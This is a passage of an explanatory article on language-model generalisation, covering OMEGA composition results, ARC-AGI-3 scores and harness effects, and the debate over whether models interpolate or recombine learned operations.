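The researchers also tested four leading models of early 2025, without further training. The models' accuracy fell to almost zero on the hardest problems, though this does not show that they lacked the necessary operations. In about 38% of its wrong responses to easy problems, DeepSeek-R1 had first reached the right answer and then changed it. In its failed attempts at matrix problems, the share of text that was calculation fell from about 65% on the easiest to under 40% on the hardest, while the calculations became more accurate.

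### Later results on the same three types

Composition worked much better when Sun and colleagues applied OMEGA's three types to programming. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training problems covered single features, such as gravity, a moving box or several balls. On unseen combinations of two features, accuracy rose from almost zero to 60–70%. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference from OMEGA to the kind of composition, because a programmer can put two simulation modules together, while the mathematics problems need a new line of reasoning.

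Other types of problem remained difficult. Accuracy was 70–85% at the trained level of difficulty but dropped to single digits at the hardest level. Accuracy stayed near zero on simulations with qualitatively different motion, such as a ball that bounces in a perfectly regular cycle.

Scores on OMEGA have also risen. In *Olmo 3*, a model with 32 billion weights scored 43.1% after supervised fine-tuning, and later versions reached 50.6% and 53.4%. These are overall scores, so they do not show which of the three types improved. Because the model's training data are open, researchers can search them for OMEGA-style problems.

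*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) used a 7-billion-weight model from the same family. The model first learned from 50,000 solutions, chosen to be either varied or similar, and then went through reinforcement learning that included some problems from OMEGA's "out-of-distribution" set. On other problems from that set, with 64 attempts at each, it solved 45.4% after varied solutions and 39.4% after similar ones. The model had therefore already trained on the types of problem in the test, though not on the test problems themselves.

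An ordinary split into training and test problems may also be too easy. According to *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), models trained by imitation did clearly worse on unseen test problems than on training problems, but this gap almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. A high score on unseen problems is therefore weak evidence that a model trained with reinforcement learning can handle new combinations or new operations.

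### ARC-AGI and the speed of change

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks for abilities that training is not supposed to supply directly. In the first two versions, a model receives pairs of inputs and outputs and must work out the rule that connects them. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced these puzzles with interactive games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no experience of the games solved all 135. The best model score at launch was 0.37%, which ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later raised to 0.50%. The table lists scores from ARC Prize's own tests, taken from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's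 Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

These figures depend on how many actions a model needs, so they are not shares of games solved. The score for each level is the number of actions needed by the second-best of ten first-time players, divided by the number the model needed, then squared and capped at 1. A model that completed every level with ten times as many actions as that player would score 1%, and one that needed 26% more would score about 63%.

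Scores also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which lets the model keep notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in that harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The weights were the same in both harnesses, so the higher score cannot be due to the model learning a new operation between the tests.

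The effect is not specific to Astra. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning between moves and summarised old text instead of cutting it off. That is almost a fivefold gain, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold one, so the two scores may not come from the same games. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general settings available to every user but not harnesses designed for ARC-AGI-3. With one hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

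### What the gains refute

*LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* describes Chollet's 2024 argument that language models were fundamentally incapable of solving novel problems, however large they became. Their poor results on ARC puzzles were among the main evidence at the time, but the recent scores have removed that evidence. They also show that a score near zero at a benchmark's launch is a poor guide to how models will perform a few months later.

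But the scores do not show what changed inside the models. Suppose a new model solves digit tasks with J that its predecessor failed. Its developer may have included J in the training data, the model may have learned to build J from operations it already had, or it may have become better at reading unfamiliar tables from solved cases. The score would be the same in each case. The developer may also have changed the model's size, training method and data at the same time.

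ARC Prize attributes Claude Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, although there is no evidence that it trained on the hidden ones. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

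### Outside which distribution?

Much of the dispute over such results is about what counts as "outside the distribution". The phrase has a definite meaning only when the reference data are specified, and those data vary widely across the tests above.

| Test | New compared with | May be familiar from |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-Mix with six skills | combinations in a large web corpus, by estimate | the same skills used separately |
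| Zhao and colleagues' held-out skills | combinations in the fine-tuning texts | single-skill texts and pretraining |
| OMEGA's transformative problems | 1,000 training problems | pretraining |
| Manufactoria | programs in any earlier text | work on finite-state automata |
| ARC-AGI-3's hidden games | the public games | games made to resemble the public ones |

The evidence may mean that models interpolate between their training examples, which are so numerous that almost every ordinary request closely resembles some of them. This would explain why the same model can write a working program in Python but fail at a short one in Brainfuck, and why Opus 5 did worse when a game combined rules in an unusual way. If so, models should also struggle with long, original work, since longer tasks are more likely to need an operation the model has not learned.

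On the other reading, general ability consists of recombination on this scale. Even short chains of known operations make far more tasks than any training set could contain, and a model that could solve them would be doing much more than retrieving similar training examples. People also build new ideas largely out of old ones, and they have limits too. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives the example of seven-dimensional noughts and crosses, which has simple rules but is extremely hard for people to play in their heads. Zhao and colleagues also found that practice with some skills helped models combine others, which supports this reading.

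The two readings disagree less than they seem to, because both accept that models can produce combinations that no training text contains. If "interpolation" includes anything that can be built from the training text in any number of steps, it covers most of what people call reasoning, and even an original proof might qualify. If it means staying close to individual examples, the Skill-Mix and bouncing-ball results are evidence that models do more than interpolate. Both readings become as circular as the missing-operation explanation if one side calls every failure out of distribution and the other blames every failure on a poor harness.
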